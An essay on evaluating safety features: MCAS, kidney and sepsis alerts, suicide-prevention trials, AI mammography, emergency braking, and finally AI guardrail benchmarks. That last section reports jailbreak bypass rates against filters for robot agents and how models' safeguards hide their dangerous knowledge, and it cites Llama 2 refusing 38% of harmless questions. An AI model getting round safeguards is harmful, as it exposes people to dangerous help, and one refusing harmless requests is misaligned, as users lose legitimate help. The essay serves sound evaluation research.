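The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. A joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing's certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. Information about MCAS was scattered across many documents, and the FAA did not know enough about the system to assess it properly. According to the House committee, FAA officials agreed in 2016 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual without knowing that Boeing had made the system more powerful.

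A simulator test could have revealed the danger if engineers had fed MCAS a false reading from one sensor, left all the resulting alarms on, and asked ordinary airline pilots to fly. Waiting for the fault to appear by chance would probably have taken hundreds of thousands of flights.

The case for releasing MCAS quickly was also much weaker than the case for air bags. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency later tested the aircraft with MCAS off and found that it was stable and had no tendency to pitch up. Boeing needed the software to meet a rule about how the controls should feel, and investigators have not credited it with preventing any crash. The corrected version compares readings from both sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never pushes the nose down further than pilots can overcome with the control column. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again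 in November 2020.

### How much two cases can prove

These histories show that a feature designed for safety can do serious harm. They are also good evidence of how the harm happened, because investigators could examine bodies, wreckage and flight recordings. Anyone designing a system that can override a driver or a surgeon therefore has good reason to check what it does when one sensor fails.

Investigators can still disagree about causes. Ethiopia's final report on Flight 302 blamed MCAS. The American and French investigators agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report said too little about the crew, who had left the engines at take-off power. Both accounts may be right, since the crash might not have happened if either the software or the crew had behaved differently. But the remedy would be better software in one case and better training in the other.

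Case histories cannot show how often safety features backfire. Suppose manufacturers introduce 1,000 features and ten of them kill people. Investigators will write ten detailed reports, and hardly anyone will write about the other 990 features. If manufacturers had introduced only 20 features, investigators would have written the same ten reports, but the risk that a new feature would kill someone would be 50 times as high. Investigators usually write no report on harms that look like ordinary accidents, such as the crashes near the Texas highway signs.

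The carmakers' 1969 warning similarly looks impressive in hindsight because it came true, but there is no list of warnings about features that turned out to be harmless. A regulator who delayed every feature that someone warned about might have saved the children in the table but allowed many more deaths elsewhere.

Analysts had to estimate even the number of lives air bags saved by comparing death rates in cars with and without the bags, rather than by investigating individual crashes. By 1997, air bags had inflated more than a million times, and the National Transportation Safety Board complained that there was little information about most of those cases. Only nine states had a separate space for air bags on their police accident forms.

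To find out how often safety features backfire, researchers would have to list a class of features before knowing the results, then measure the effect of each one. NHTSA has come closest to doing this for cars. It began evaluating the effectiveness of safety technologies in 1975, and Kahane (2015) reviews the evidence for those associated with federal vehicle standards. But technologies that have become part of a federal standard have already passed much scrutiny, so their record may be better than that of warning signs or software that nobody had to test.

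## Randomised trials of safety measures

Researchers have tested some warnings and software in randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the safety measure. If the groups are large, they are very similar in every other respect, including ones that nobody thought to measure. If more people die in one group, the difference is due to either the safety measure or chance.

### The parachute argument

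Some measures seem too obviously good to need a trial. Two British doctors, Gordon Smith and Jill Pell, made this point in a satirical 2003 article in the medical journal *BMJ*. They noted that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes, and proposed that the strongest advocates of trials take part in one.

Parachutes do not need a randomised trial to show that they save lives. Almost everyone who falls from an aircraft without one dies, while only about 1 parachute jump in 90,000 is fatal. Luck or differences between the jumpers could not explain a gap that wide. It is much harder to say which other safety measures can do without a trial.

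In 2018, four medical researchers examined 822 articles that cited the satire and found 35 that likened a particular medical practice to a parachute. Randomised trials had been completed, halted or begun for 22 of these practices. The trials showed a benefit for six practices, did not support five and gave mixed results for five. Trials of two more had been halted, and trials of the other four were still under way. Where the researchers could calculate the size of a benefit, doctors had to treat between three and nine patients to help one.

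This doesn't mean that most obviously good measures fail. Doctors probably compare a practice to a parachute when somebody has questioned it, and researchers mostly run trials where there is doubt. The 13 practices without a trial include emergency treatment to keep a patient's airway open, which is much more like a parachute than most of them. But people with medical training wrote the 35 articles and were sure of the practices they defended, and their confidence was a poor guide to what a trial would find.

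Most safety features also matter far less often than parachutes do. A parachute saves a life on nearly every jump, while smoke alarms save lives in only a tiny share of the homes that have them. A feature needed so rarely could be useless, or slightly harmful, for years without its users noticing.

### An alert for failing kidneys

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. It is common among hospital patients and often causes no symptoms. Blood tests can show it as a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, but doctors often overlook the result. Software can compare each new test with the patient's earlier ones and warn the doctor if creatinine has risen.

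In June 2014, NHS England (2014) ordered hospitals to install such software by March 9, 2015. It described a patient whose kidney injury went unrecognised over a weekend while staff gave drugs that are unsafe in kidney failure. It also cited estimates that the condition contributed to 100,000 deaths in hospital and that a quarter to a third of cases might be preventable. Preventing even 1 percent of those deaths would have saved 1,000 people, so many patients could have died while hospitals waited for a trial.

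The order required laboratories to produce the warning and send it to the hospital's computer system. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* (Sykes, Nipah and colleagues, 2017) reports that hospitals could decide how to bring it to a doctor's attention. Nobody had yet published a randomised trial that assigned individual patients to such alerts. The first, published in 2015, included 2,393 patients at one American hospital and found that alerts sent to doctors' pagers changed neither treatment nor outcomes. Specialists from five countries met to discuss the alerts that September, six months after the English deadline. They concluded that hospitals should not adopt alerts without rigorously assessing the benefits and risks, in a randomised trial where possible, according to *Impact of electronic-alerting of acute kidney injury* (Hoste, Kashani and colleagues,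 2016).

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) describes a larger, later trial in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. When someone authorised to order treatment opened the record of a patient with kidney injury, the hospital's software randomly assigned that patient to one of two groups. For one group, a pop-up warned of the injury and offered a list of tests to order. The pop-up reappeared each time someone opened the record, until that person had agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis. For the other group, the software logged the alert but did not display it.

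The trial enrolled 6,030 patents between March 2018 and December 2019. Within 14 days, 21.3 percent of patients in the alert group and 20.9 percent of those in the other group had died, started dialysis or suffered worse kidney injury (relative risk 1.02, 95 percent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Doctors had evidently seen the alerts, since they recorded the diagnosis for 70 percent of patients in the alert group and 63 percent in the other, and ordered intravenous fluids slightly more often for the alert group.

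The overall death rate was 8.9 percent in both groups, but results differed greatly between the four teaching hospitals and the two others.

| Hospitals | Deaths with the alert | Deaths without the alert | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74–1.06) |
| Two non-teaching | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22–2.72) |

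If patients with the alert had died at the same rate as those without it, there would have been about 27 fewer deaths at the non-teaching hospitals and about 27 more at the teaching hospitals, leaving the total almost unchanged. The apparent benefit at the teaching hospitals could easily be due to chance, but the apparent harm at the two non-teaching hospitals is harder to dismiss.

### Whether the alert killed anyone

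Checking many groups can produce false results, and Wilson and colleagues partly guarded against this. In May 2018, before switching on the alert in either of the hospitals where harm later appeared, they added a plan to test whether its effect differed between hospitals. But they separated teaching from non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results.

The alert's effect on deaths differed between the two kinds of hospital with a P value of 0.001, which means that if the effect were the same everywhere, chance would produce a difference at least that large about once in 1,000 comparisons. Six hospitals can be split into two groups in 31 ways, so someone who tried them all would have at most about a 3 percent chance of getting such a result by luck. Trying all four outcomes as well (death, dialysis, worse kidney injury and the three combined) would raise that limit to about 12 percent.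 Teaching status is also a more natural division than most of the 31, so a fluke is unlikely but still plausible.

Other evidence suggests that the harm was real. In the two years before the trial, 8.6 percent of patients with kidney injury at the non-teaching hospitals died within 14 days, the same as in the trial's group without alerts, so that group's death rate was not unusually low. Adjusting for differences in age, illness and other characteristics reduced the relative risk from 1.82 to 1.58, but the confidence interval still excluded 1.

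The main reason for doubt is that nobody has found a cause. The researchers suspected that doctors had given too much fluid, but the data did not support this. They also could not explain the deaths by patients' other drugs, by which staff received the alert, or by how many other alerts staff had to deal with. Patients at the non-teaching hospitals died more often with the alert, but their kidney injury did not clearly progress more often. If doctors had responded to the alert by treating the kidneys badly, both would probably have increased.

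The researchers could only guess at the cause. The alert may have distracted doctors from something more urgent or prompted them to act when they should have waited, and larger hospitals may have had systems that caught the resulting mistakes. The researchers call the finding a hypothesis and warn against attributing it to the lack of teaching.

None of the patients had agreed to take part. The hospitals' ethics boards waived consent because an alert seemed unlikely to affect anyone's welfare, and because asking patients would have told those in the group without alerts about their diagnosis. An outside safety board reviewed the results four times during the trial but never examined each hospital's results separately, so it had no reason to stop the alert at the two non-teaching hospitals.

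Even if the deaths were due to chance, the trial gives hospitals little reason to use this alert. The software generated more than 226,000 alerts, including the hidden ones, for 3,632 staff, and the patients whose doctors saw the alerts did no better.

### Why before-and-after studies looked better

Hospitals that compared their results before and after introducing alerts mostly reported improvements. In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) count ten studies without random assignment, seven of which reported better patient outcomes. At one British hospital in Sykes and colleagues' review, 30-day survival rose from 76.3 to 80.5 percent within six months. In Liverpool, deaths in hospital fell by 23 percent.

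Nicholas Selby, who had reported the improvement in survival, then led a randomised trial in five English hospitals. The trial, reported by Selby, Casula and colleagues in *An Organisational Level Programme of Intervention for Acute Kidney Injury*, used a stepped-wedge design, in which every hospital eventually gets the measure, in random order. All five began without alerts. Every three months, one more hospital introduced them, along with staff training and a checklist of basic care.

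The trial covered 24,059 episodes of kidney injury, more than twice as many as the researchers needed to detect the improvement that earlier studies had reported. The programme did not reduce deaths within 30 days (odds ratio 1.04, confidence interval 0.91 to 1.21), but the median hospital stay was 0.7 days shorter and staff carried out more of the recommended checks.

One reason for the disagreement is that a before-and-after study can't separate the alert's effect from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time. Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023), in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, tested a different alert, a pop-up that suggested stopping particular drugs in patients with kidney injury. They had planned to compare their results with the hospitals' older records, in which 16.8 percent of similar patients had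 died, started dialysis or got worse. But the trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when patients were sicker, and the figure was 23.1 percent with the alert and 25.3 percent without it. A before-and-after study would have suggested that the alert made these outcomes more than a third more common, whereas the randomised comparison suggests that it made them slightly less common, if it had any effect.

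Usually, though, the background trend makes alerts look more effective than they are. Hospitals tend to introduce alerts as part of a wider effort to improve care, and that effort may save lives with or without the software. Season can have the same effect if a study starts in winter and ends in summer. Selby and colleagues found that kidney injury was more common in winter and had to allow for the season in their analysis.

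Alerts can also lower the death rate by changing who gets the diagnosis. Suppose a hospital identifies 1,000 patients with kidney injury, of whom 200 die. It introduces an alert, doctors order more blood tests, and they find another 120 mild cases, of whom 6 die, as they would have without the alert. The death rate falls from 20 to 18.4 percent, although the alert has saved nobody. In the English trial, the number of recorded cases rose by 12 percent, but the increase was the same for mild and severe injuries, so it probably distorted the results little.

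The same problem complicates the most impressive of the before-and-after studies, which included 64,512 patients with kidney injury. Their death rate fell from 10.2 to 9.4 percent after an American hospital group introduced software to support doctors' decisions. The rate among patients without kidney injury did not change, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation. But Selby and colleagues mention that recorded cases rose in that study too, so some of the fall may have come from counting milder cases.

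Researchers can introduce a further bias by comparing patients whose doctors completed a checklist with those whose doctors did not. A patient may die within hours, before the doctor can complete one, and a doctor who fills one in promptly is probably attentive in other ways. Matching the patients by age and illness does not remove either difference.

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies tested different measures. Many of the favourable studies tested an alert with a checklist, training or specialist nurses, while the six-hospital American trial tested little more than the alert. But the English trial included a checklist and training and still found no fall in deaths. In the trial by Li and colleagues in Nanjing, China, the alert was a text message with advice on treatment. Doctors who received it ordered urine tests for 36 percent of patients, compared with 13 percent in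 the other group, and halved the use of a class of painkillers that can damage the kidneys, but kidney function and deaths were about the same in both groups.

A trial will underestimate the benefit of alerts if doctors learn from them to watch for kidney injury and so take better care of patients in the group without alerts. In the six-hospital trial, however, the difference between the groups did not shrink as doctors gained experience. The English trial avoided most of this problem by assigning whole hospitals rather than individual patients, and it found no reduction in deaths either.

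Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients, six of them randomised trials. The relative risk of death with alerts was 0.96 (confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03), and a further analysis suggested that alerts were unlikely to cut deaths by as much as 10 percent. Kidney injury got worse less often with alerts, but this result relied heavily on the non-randomised studies. Dialysis was 16 percent more common with alerts. That could mean doctors treated patients sooner or treated some unnecessarily, and Chen and colleagues rate the evidence as very uncertain.

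Among the 13 studies, results for deaths did not differ significantly between trials and other studies, which seems to contradict the contrast described above. But the 13 did not include Selby's trial or three favourable studies, namely the Liverpool report, Selby's earlier study and the one with 64,512 patients.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless recommend that each hospital set up its own alert system, which is hard to justify from their figures on deaths. England has continued with its alerts, and GIRFT's *Tackling unwarranted variation in the detection and alerting of acute kidney injury* announces guidance to make them more uniform.

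### Online help for people with suicidal thoughts

*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) tested two short online programmes for people at risk of suicide in four American health systems. Health services can identify many of these people from appointment questionnaires, but they don't have enough therapists to offer each of them intensive treatment. A short online programme seems like an obvious way to help, since it costs little and leaves patients free to use other care.

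Between March 2015 and September 2018, researchers randomly assigned 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts to one of three groups. They offered the first group care management, in which staff sent messages to check on patients' risk and arrange follow-up care. They offered the second group online training in four skills, including mindfulness and paced breathing, from dialectical behaviour therapy, an established treatment for people who harm themselves. A coach sent this group reminders and encouragement. The researchers did not contact the third group, according to the trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt*.

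| Group | Patients analysed | Patients who harmed themselves within 18 months | Hazard ratio (97.5% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 6,187 | 162 | – |
| Care management | 6,230 | 172 | 1.07 (0.84–1.37) |
| Skills training | 6,227 | 206 | 1.29 (1.02–1.64) |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups. Here, 1.29 means that at any given time, patients offered the training who had not yet harmed themselves during the trial were about 29 percent more likely to do so than similar patients receiving usual care. The researchers used 97.5 percent intervals rather than 95 because comparing two programmes with usual care gave them two chances of a false result.

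The finding is only just significant, because the interval begins at 1.02. When the researchers counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, the hazard ratio was 1.34, and with a broader definition of self-harm it was 1.17. Both point towards harm, but neither is significant. Patients in touch with a coach might also have been more willing to tell a doctor about self-harm, which would increase the number of recorded cases even if self-harm had not become more common. But the care management group also had contact with staff, and its recorded cases hardly rose.

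Only 39 percent of the patients offered skills training actively took part. If the training harmed only them, and they started with the same risk as everyone else, it must have raised their risk by about 70 percent. That seems a large effect for lessons in breathing and mindfulness. Perhaps the offer itself harmed some people who had hoped for a therapist and were offered online lessons instead. The trial can't show whether the training or the offer caused the harm, because the researchers assigned people to be offered the course, not to complete it.

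Simon and colleagues reported that these particular low-intensity programmes had no benefit over usual care, according to Psychiatric News (2022). They did not conclude that health services should stop looking for people at risk. Everyone in the trial could see a mental health specialist, and SPRC's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* points out that the results might differ for people who can't.

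Without a comparison group, the training would have looked harmless, because about 97 percent of the patients offered it had no recorded self-harm in the following 18 months. The difference from usual care was only about 43 people, all of whom had been thinking about suicide before the programme began.

### AI in breast cancer screening

Trials can also show that a measure is safe enough to adopt. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, so that one can catch what the other misses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which AI chose whether each mammogram needed two radiologists or only one. The AI also helped the radiologists look for signs of cancer. Some women therefore lost the second human check, and a cancer could go unnoticed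 if the AI chose wrongly.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the usual two radiologists. They mainly compared the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a screening has found nothing and before the next one is due. This was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at worst slightly less good than the one it replaces. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would meet this standard if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of 20 percent or more.

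There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The AI therefore passed narrowly, but the trial did not show that it reduced interval cancers. Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it. In both groups, about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm.

The higher detection rate may overstate the benefit. Based on the percentages, screening found nearly 80 more cancers with AI than without it (about 340 versus 260), but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might have been found just as usefully at the next screening, and a few might never have caused illness, so treating them would have done more harm than good. However, AI improved detection of invasive cancers, which have spread into nearby tissue, but not of cancers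 still confined to where they started, which are more often harmless. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

Gommers and colleagues conclude that health services may consider using the system. The evidence so far is better for the AI than for the pop-ups shown to doctors, though before these trials most people would probably have worried more about letting AI replace a radiologist.

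### What limits a trial

Trials take years. The suicide-prevention trial enrolled its first patients in 2015 and reported its results in 2022. The Swedish trial began in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. By then, the maker might well have replaced the software that the trial tested.

A feature may also change during a trial. The English hospitals revised their checklists during the first three months of use. In September 2016, a laboratory computer system serving three of the five broke down, which stopped the alerts there, and the researchers had to extend the trial. The American hospitals suspended their alerts for two weeks to upgrade their records software. These were small interruptions, but a company that updates its product every week would be testing dozens of versions in one trial. It could still randomly assign people to get whatever version was current and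 learn whether the product helped them on average, but not which updates had helped or hurt.

The hospitals that take part in a trial may not resemble those that later adopt the measure. Only 13 percent of the patients in the six-hospital trial were at the two non-teaching hospitals. If the researchers had left those two out, they would have reported a death rate of 7.9 percent with the alert and 9.0 percent without it, and the alert might now be considered safe. The Nanjing trial took place in a single teaching hospital. Its software could not screen out every ineligible patient, so the researchers analysed only 2,208 of the 4,536 patients assigned.

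Cost is a smaller obstacle for software trials than for drug trials. The American hospitals' records system selected patients, assigned them and logged the alerts automatically, so nobody had to recruit participants. But automated trials still need very large samples to detect rare harms, and many people would still object to randomised trials of policies they would otherwise accept.

A trial is even harder when officials adopt a measure everywhere at once, as the FDA did with its antidepressant warnings. England avoided this partly by accident, because its 2014 order let hospitals decide how to notify doctors. The five hospitals in Selby's trial ran the required software from the start, but each held back the alerts until its turn came. NHS England could have randomly chosen when each hospital in the country switched on its alerts. A trial with so many more hospitals would have had a much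 better chance of showing whether alerts are dangerous in smaller ones.

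## Tests that put no one at risk

A trial can hurt the people in it, as the kidney alert may have done at two hospitals. Before exposing anyone to a feature, developers can test it on dummies, run it with its output hidden, or have it classify prepared examples. These methods are usually quicker and cheaper than a trial, but they don't show how people will respond to the feature in use.

### Emergency brakes on a test track

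Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. NHTSA adopted a standard for it in May 2024. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives a year.

In most of the tests, a driver steers the car straight towards a dummy car or pedestrian and releases the accelerator when the car gives its warning. The car passes if it never touches the dummy. In some runs a machine also presses the brake pedal, but only moderately, as a hesitant driver might, and the car has to supply the rest of the braking. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* gives these scenarios:

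| What is ahead | Speed of the tested car (mph, rounded) | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 6–50, or 43–62 with the pedal pressed | Avoid it |
| Car moving at 12 mph | 25–50, or 43–62 with the pedal pressed | Avoid it |
| Car at the same speed, 12–40 m ahead, that brakes | 31 or 50 | Avoid it |
| Adult crossing the road | 6–37 | Avoid them |
| Child coming out from behind parked cars | 6–31 | Avoid them |
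| Adult standing in the lane | 6–34 | Avoid them |
| Adult walking along the lane | 6–40 | Avoid them |
| Steel plate lying on the road | 50 | Not brake hard |
| Gap between two parked cars | 50 | Not brake hard |

The last two scenarios check for false alarms, which can cause a crash if the driver behind doesn't react in time. Road crews cover holes with steel plates, and some earlier sensors registered the plates as obstacles. In both scenarios, the car's own braking must add less than 0.25 g to any braking by the driver. At 0.25 g, a car loses about 5.5 miles per hour every second. Consumer Reports thought passengers would notice this, and wanted the limit to be zero.

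The tests are run on a dry, straight, nearly flat track, with clean sensors and no rain or fog. Every test with a dummy car is in daylight, although about half of fatal rear-end crashes happen at other times. Some of the pedestrian tests are run in the dark, when 77 percent of pedestrian deaths occur, but the child pedestrian test is not. The rules also keep bridges and overhead signs off the route, so a car that wrongly brakes for them could still pass.

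NHTSA acknowledges that its two false-alarm tests are "by no means comprehensive". One industry group objected that a carmaker could program a car to pass any particular false-alarm test. NHTSA replied that it cannot test every situation, but that this is no reason to test none. That seems right, since even a narrow test can stop a known fault from coming back.

Carmakers also asked NHTSA to pass any car that avoided the dummy in five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused in November 2024, and expects a car to pass every run. A car that avoids the dummy 80 percent of the time has an 85 percent chance of passing at least five runs out of seven, but only a 21 percent chance of passing all seven. Even a car that avoids it 99 percent of the time has a 7 percent chance of failing at least once in seven runs.

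Carmakers therefore have a strong incentive to make their cars brake earlier and more readily. Several of them warned that the strict tests would lead to more needless braking, according to Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024). As with smoke alarms, only a better sensor would avoid this trade-off. NHTSA had some evidence that better sensors were practical. One car it tested in 2023 met the requirements for avoiding other cars and cost less than the average new car. The carmakers' association answered that even this car had hit the dummy in some runs of the hardest test.

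The two false-alarm tests can't settle who is right. If a car drives over the steel plate five times without braking, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that it would brake for fewer than 45 percent of such plates, and can't say anything about how it would respond to bridges.

The standard took effect in July 2024, but carmakers have until September 2029 to comply. In a press release of November 24, 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA proposed moving the date to September 2031. It said that 2025 model-year cars still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the extension "an unnecessary delay".

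Nearly all new American cars already have a version of emergency braking under a voluntary commitment (IIHS, *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026), so the delay would not keep it off the road. But if NHTSA's estimate of 362 lives saved a year is right, and carmakers make no improvements until they have to, waiting two more years would eventually lead to about 720 more deaths.

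Poor performance at high speed is a weak reason to delay stricter automatic braking software. A car that slows from 60 to 20 miles per hour before it hits something fails the test, but it may still save the driver's life. Braking without cause would be a better reason for delay, and NHTSA has asked the public for data on how often it happens. Carmakers could collect some of this data without risk by running the stricter software, disconnected from the brakes, in ordinary cars and counting how often it would have braked without cause.

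### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals can test software in much the same way. In a silent trial, the hospital connects the software to its live patient records but sends the results to a log that doctors and nurses can't see, so the software doesn't affect patients' care. Researchers decide beforehand what counts as a case of the illness and how high a score would trigger an alert. Once the patients have left hospital or died, the researchers work out who had the illness and compare this with the log. This shows how many cases the software would have caught, how early, and how many alerts the staff would have received.

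Developers usually build such software from old records, which can make it look better than it is. The record of a blood test may show the time a nurse took the sample, even though the doctor got the result two hours later. Software that uses the recorded time appears to give two hours' more warning than it could in practice. *From Algorithm to Bedside* warns that tests on data from the developer's own source almost always overstate how well a model will work in real use.

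The best-known example is a model for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 percent increase in mortality, so an early warning seems useful. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released the model in 2018. It gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

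In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of a model that predicts sepsis. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it generated alerts on 18 percent of all hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63 percent chance of getting a higher score than one without it. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. AUROCs at other hospitals ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so a good result at one hospital did not guarantee a good result at another.

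Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems. The new version sent the alerts while the old one kept calculating scores in the background, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients.

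The new version was clearly better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the health system, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare the four health systems, the researchers set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of the cases they analysed.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to trigger an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
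| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Patients without sepsis who triggered an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Patients with an alert who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. Epic advises ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis by then (last row). At Michigan, that left 70 percent of cases, and the model gave a useful warning for 60 percent of those, or about 42 percent of all cases.

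The definition of a correct alert also changes the result. In the table, an alert is correct if the patient developed sepsis at any later point in the visit. If sepsis must follow within four hours, one in every 24 to 69 scores above the threshold is correct.

A silent trial like this does not need to take long. The Michigan data cover four months but include 1,345 cases of sepsis, enough to measure the detection rate to within about three percentage points. Hospitals that adopted the first version in 2018 could have discovered its weaknesses that year. More than 100 organisations were still using that version in August 2025.

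Hiding the output also makes the measurement more reliable. If a visible alert prompts a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, a researcher will count the alert as false even though it was right. A visible alert can also help create the case it predicted. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected when a doctor had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and an alert can prompt those orders. The new version's alerts were visible, so either effect could have distorted its results. The second effect was probably small, because recorded sepsis was about as common after the new version arrived as before.

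### Why an accurate alert may not help

Suppose 1,000 patients develop sepsis and the software flags 600 of them beforehand. Doctors are already treating 300 of these. Staff notice the alert and act on it in time for 150 of the other 300, and the earlier treatment saves 1 in 20 of those, or 7 or 8 people. If one alert in five is right, the software also flags 2,400 patients without sepsis. If doctors give a tenth of them antibiotics, 240 people risk side effects from drugs they don't need.

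A silent trial can measure the 600 and the 2,400, and estimate how many patients the doctors had already noticed. Wong and colleagues did something similar by checking when doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a blood test for lactate, which rises in severe illness. The median correct alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first of these orders. But a silent trial can't measure how many alerts staff would ignore, or what treatment they would give in response. The kidney alerts identified kidney injury from blood tests but did not reduce deaths.

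Staff may also stop tolerating the alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. A silent trial in 2019 could not have predicted this, because the patients and the nurses' workload later changed.

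A randomised trial is therefore still needed to show that patients benefit. The silent trial is useful mainly for rejecting bad software early. A hospital has little reason to test a model on patients after finding that it misses two-thirds of cases.

### Benchmarks for AI safety filters

An AI safety filter, or guardrail, checks what a user asks a model to do, or what the model is about to do, and blocks anything it classifies as dangerous. Developers test filters on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of requests already labelled harmful or harmless. They measure the bypass rate, which is the share of harmful requests the filter lets through, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless requests it blocks.

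Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, whether a filter blocks them or the model refuses. For example, a model might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, although the user only wants to stop a computer program. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a benchmark that includes 250 harmless questions of this sort. Llama 2, Meta's main model at the time, fully refused 38 percent of them. A low bypass rate is an achievement only if the filter also lets harmless requests through, because a filter that blocked everything would have a bypass rate of zero.

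Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six filters for AI models that control household robots. The robots worked in a simulated house, so they could start a fire without hurting anyone. The researchers used 300 harmful instructions, disguised by five kinds of jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards), and 300 harmless ones. They recorded how often the filter let an instruction through and how often the robot then actually did the harm. These are some of the averages over the five jailbreaks, with GPT-4o controlling the robot:

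| Filter | Bypass rate | Harm carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, reading the instruction | 40.0% | 20.1% |
| The same, with the robot's camera image | 54.5% | 28.6% |
| EMBGuard, reading the instruction | 33.1% | 19.7% |
| EMBGuard, with the robot's camera image | 64.1% | 32.4% |
| RoboGuard, reading the robot's plan | 82.1% | 23.9% |

Adding the camera image made both filters worse, even though an image of a candle next to a curtain should help a filter predict a fire. Wang and colleagues suggest that simply combining images with text can dilute the signs of danger in the text.

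The bypass rate alone can mislead. RoboGuard, which checks the robot's plan, let through about twice as many instructions as Llama Guard did when checking the instructions themselves, but the robot carried out only slightly more harm. Many of the plans RoboGuard let through probably would not have worked anyway.

No single filter was best at all three of stopping harm, allowing harmless tasks and running quickly. Simulations are also limited because the robot can only cause the kinds of accident that the programmers built into the simulated house.

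### Testing with and without the safeguards

Llama Guard reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 47.7 to 20.1 percent. Without the first row of that table, which shows the results with no filter, a reader might think it prevented 80 percent of the harm, when more than half of the attacks failed even without it. Harmless tasks need the same comparison, since a robot that fails to make coffee with the filter might also fail without it.

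Testing a model without its safeguards also shows what could happen if someone gets around them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, illustrate this with models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry with questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. Then they rewrote the questions as requests from someone trying to make a chemical weapon.

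OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with fewer than 15 percent of the dangerous requests, so they looked about equally safe. But o1 answered at least 70 percent of the chemistry questions correctly, and Gemini only 45 percent. Anyone who disabled the safeguards or stole the model would get much more help from o1. A test of knowledge alone would have made o1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o look about equally dangerous, even though GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests.

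### What a benchmark leaves out

A filter can do well on a benchmark but fail when the same danger appears in another form. A plan to leak private data might appear in a user's request or in a log of an AI agent's actions. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that filters trained on one format often fail on others.

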